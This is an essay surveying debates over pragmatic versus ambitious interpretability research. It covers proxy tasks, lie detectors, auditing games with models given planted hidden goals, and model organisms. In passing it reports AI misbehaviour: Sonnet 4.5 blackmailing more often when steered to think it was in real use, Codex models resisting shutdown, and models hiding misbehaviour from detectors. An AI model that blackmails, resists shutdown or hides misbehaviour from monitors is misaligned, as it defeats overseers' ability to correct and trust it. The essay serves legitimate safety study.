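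The team chose this approach partly because it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives substantial weight to AGI arriving in two to five. It also expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models, which makes Sonnet 4.5 a reasonable stand-in for them. Someone who expects AGI to be very different has less reason to study Sonnet 4.5 closely, but the team replies that this person should also be less excited about almost all experimental safety research. The team would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

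### Exploring before choosing a task

The DeepMind team says researchers can start without a proxy task. They can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the period at most once.

For example, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning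 model only to determine when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic explores more freely. According to Google DeepMind, the team picks an interesting question and tries SAE features, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide.

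The Sonnet 4.5 work began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour would have been a bad target to optimise, because the researchers could have raised it by picking whichever direction made the model behave worst. Stopping the model from mentioning tests was a safer target, but many directions did that without increasing blackmail, so the researchers couldn't use it to choose a direction. They had to explore further to understand why only some directions increased blackmail.

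Another project, led by Christina Lu under Lindsey's supervision, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two, the researchers noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent this character. They then arrived at their first measurable question, which was whether holding the model at the Assistant end of this direction would make it resist jailbreaks without losing capabilities. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have made no progress if it had begun with a proxy task.

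One explanation for the success of Lindsey's team is that it had good judgement and early access to new models and private training records, where there is still a lot to find. On this view, how long to explore depends on how likely a setting is to contain something new, so a researcher working on a well-studied open model should stop sooner. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few successful projects, and nobody at Anthropic or elsewhere has published how many explorations failed.

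### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that catches only lies accompanied by an explicit admission in the chain of thought, such as "I should lie now". Suppose that 95 of 100 lies in a benchmark come with an admission. Detector A catches all of these and nothing else, so it scores 95%. Detector B catches 70% of lies, with or without an admission, so it scores 70%. If a future model makes an admission in only 5 of 100 lies, A will catch 5% and B will still catch 70%, so researchers who had relied on the benchmark would have developed the wrong detector.

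The team recommends that researchers regularly look for ways success on the task could differ from success on the goal, try other data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to notice when a task has stopped tracking the goal. Researchers use a proxy because they can't measure the goal, so they can't simply compare the two.

Using several proxies with different weaknesses is a partial solution. The post gives two examples that researchers have since tried with similar tools: finding a model organism's hidden goal, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The CHIVE results showed no gain on the second task from three tools that had helped with the first. A team that used only auditing games would not have discovered this, although the different results don't show which test is closer to the goal.

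The DeepMind team had its own doubts about auditing games. In an early one, the auditors had a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to plant the model's hidden goal, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. For other problems, the team thinks today's proxies are so poor that researchers should usually wait to study them. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in them very important. But nobody knows what these models will look like, so they are hard to study productively now.

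Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate achievements, and that researchers who pursue both will end up pursuing only the metric. He argues that they do the extra work of using a model's internals but compete with methods that don't need it. Their methods survive if they beat those baselines, even if they explain nothing. His example is natural-language autoencoders, which may fail on both counts because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may mention reasoning that never took place.

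The post already addresses part of this. It distinguishes new methods from new insights and requires only methods to beat a baseline. To support an insight, researchers can test a prediction that would probably fail if the insight were wrong. For example, members of the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

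But a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The three-step account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names worked on its template but failed elsewhere. Yogesh is also right that a project can succeed on a metric without producing understanding. The DeepMind team acknowledges this about the Sonnet 4.5 work, which it classes as control rather than interpretability. Whether that is a problem depends on the researcher's goal.

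### Current models or imitations of future ones

One commenter on the post agreed with its emphasis on useful tasks but thought it favored the wrong setting. The commenter argued that future models will probably understand their situation better and may scheme against their developers, so a model organism built to do these things could be more informative than an ordinary current model.

The commenter's example was prefilling a model's answer, which works well for extracting secrets from current models, perhaps because they don't recognise it. Researchers could train a model organism to recognise prefilling, then use it to compare prefilling with methods that read activations. Those methods might then outperform prefilling, which tests on an ordinary model would not show.

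One of the post's authors replied that model organisms are good for testing a specific problem that researchers expect in future models, but not for open-ended exploration. The commenter largely agreed, though he still wanted more research on methods to use model organisms. The author preferred a real model whenever one already showed the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Both positions depend on a guess about how the problem will change as models improve. Researchers who study a current model assume that it will stay similar, while those who build a model organism assume that they can predict the change and imitate it well enough. The second assumption looks harder to satisfy after the 2026 experiments described earlier, in which the way researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily tools could read it. In the prefilling experiment, researchers would need to plant the same awareness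 in several ways before trusting the new ranking.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares this to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but the output of each run is limited and may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to give researchers the same advantage when they can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming.

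He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers have a better chance of predicting whether a safety method will work on a new kind of system if they know why it works. If they know only that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning. Gao and the DeepMind team therefore disagree partly because they expect different kinds of future systems.

Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he looks for it in stricter tests of explanations:

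- To test an explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict the feature's activations, put the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and check whether the model still performs as well. This is more demanding than the explanation scores described earlier, because the model has to run on the predictions.
- To test a circuit, they use a technique called causal scrubbing. They replace activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and check that the model's performance doesn't fall.

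Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest form of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress. He worries more about incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. The DeepMind team would instead judge reverse engineering, like any other method, by what it achieves on practical tasks.

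As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits in his team's sparse models with the earlier circuit for names in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The test was also somewhat stricter, because everything outside the circuit was set to its average over all the training text, whereas the earlier study used averages over the template's sentences. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to take GPT-2 as it was.

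He doesn't expect this method to scale to the largest models, but he hopes that by fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1, researchers would learn how to understand one the size of GPT-2, and so on. One commenter proposed starting even smaller, with one layer, then two, then four. Interest in very small networks has continued in 2026. For example, *AlgZoo*, a January post, is about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

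This plan works only if understanding builds up from one model to the next. The record from toy models, described earlier, only partly supports that assumption. Potts is more optimistic and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products.

Another commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering a single question with certainty wouldn't be much easier, since researchers would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. They could settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than those of the pragmatic approach, but then it is unclear what makes the project ambitious. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

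A third commenter defended Gao by describing a limit of simpler tools. If developers keep adjusting a model until a detector stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model that hides its misbehaviour better. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the misbehaviour. This commenter thought that current research on full understanding could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. The DeepMind team is willing to wait about that long for results, but it cares most about results within two to five years.

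### Discoveries that nobody can plan

In a comment on the DeepMind post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will help are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he thinks that work without this aim can easily do harm. He considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of AI safety research, but worries that it moves in the wrong direction.

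Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Neither side has much evidence. Newton and Darwin succeeded by following their curiosity, but few people remember those whose curiosity led nowhere.

The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team claims only that the next researcher should probably choose something more practical, because curiosity-driven research already attracts too many people. It gives no count of researchers to support this, and finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on full reverse engineering in particular.

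*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the post with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope and showed Venice's senators ships 50 miles away, and they doubled his salary for it. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

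A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, since Galileo explored a setting where he had reason to expect an answer to a major question, although he had no two-week deadline for showing that Jupiter's moons were useful.

Bau's deeper disagreement is about what interpretability is for. He considers lie detection less important than helping people understand the world, for instance by teaching them things only AI systems have learned. He also wants to know what thinking and belief are, and AI gives scientists a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. A researcher with these aims doesn't need a proxy for AGI safety. The DeepMind team agrees, but maintains that even purely scientific claims need objective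 tests.

### Who can study the leading models

Researchers who prefer realistic settings can act on that preference more easily if they work at an AI company. Nobody outside Anthropic could have steered Sonnet 4.5, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. Even the DeepMind team couldn't examine the internals of OpenAI's Codex models to see why they resisted shutdown.

The team acknowledges its advantages but believes its approach also suits outsiders, partly because simple methods need less computing power. The shutdown case supports this, because outsiders can follow its two steps, reading the chain of thought and editing the prompt, with any closed model that shows its reasoning.

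Researchers outside AI companies who want to work with activations have to use open models, which may not show the behaviour they care about. They can wait for an open model that does, or train one to show it. The DeepMind post mentions researchers who used synthetic documents to make an open model behave differently when it thought it was being tested. Model organisms may therefore be the best option available to a university group, even if they are a second choice for Anthropic or Google, which can study the real behaviour in their own models.
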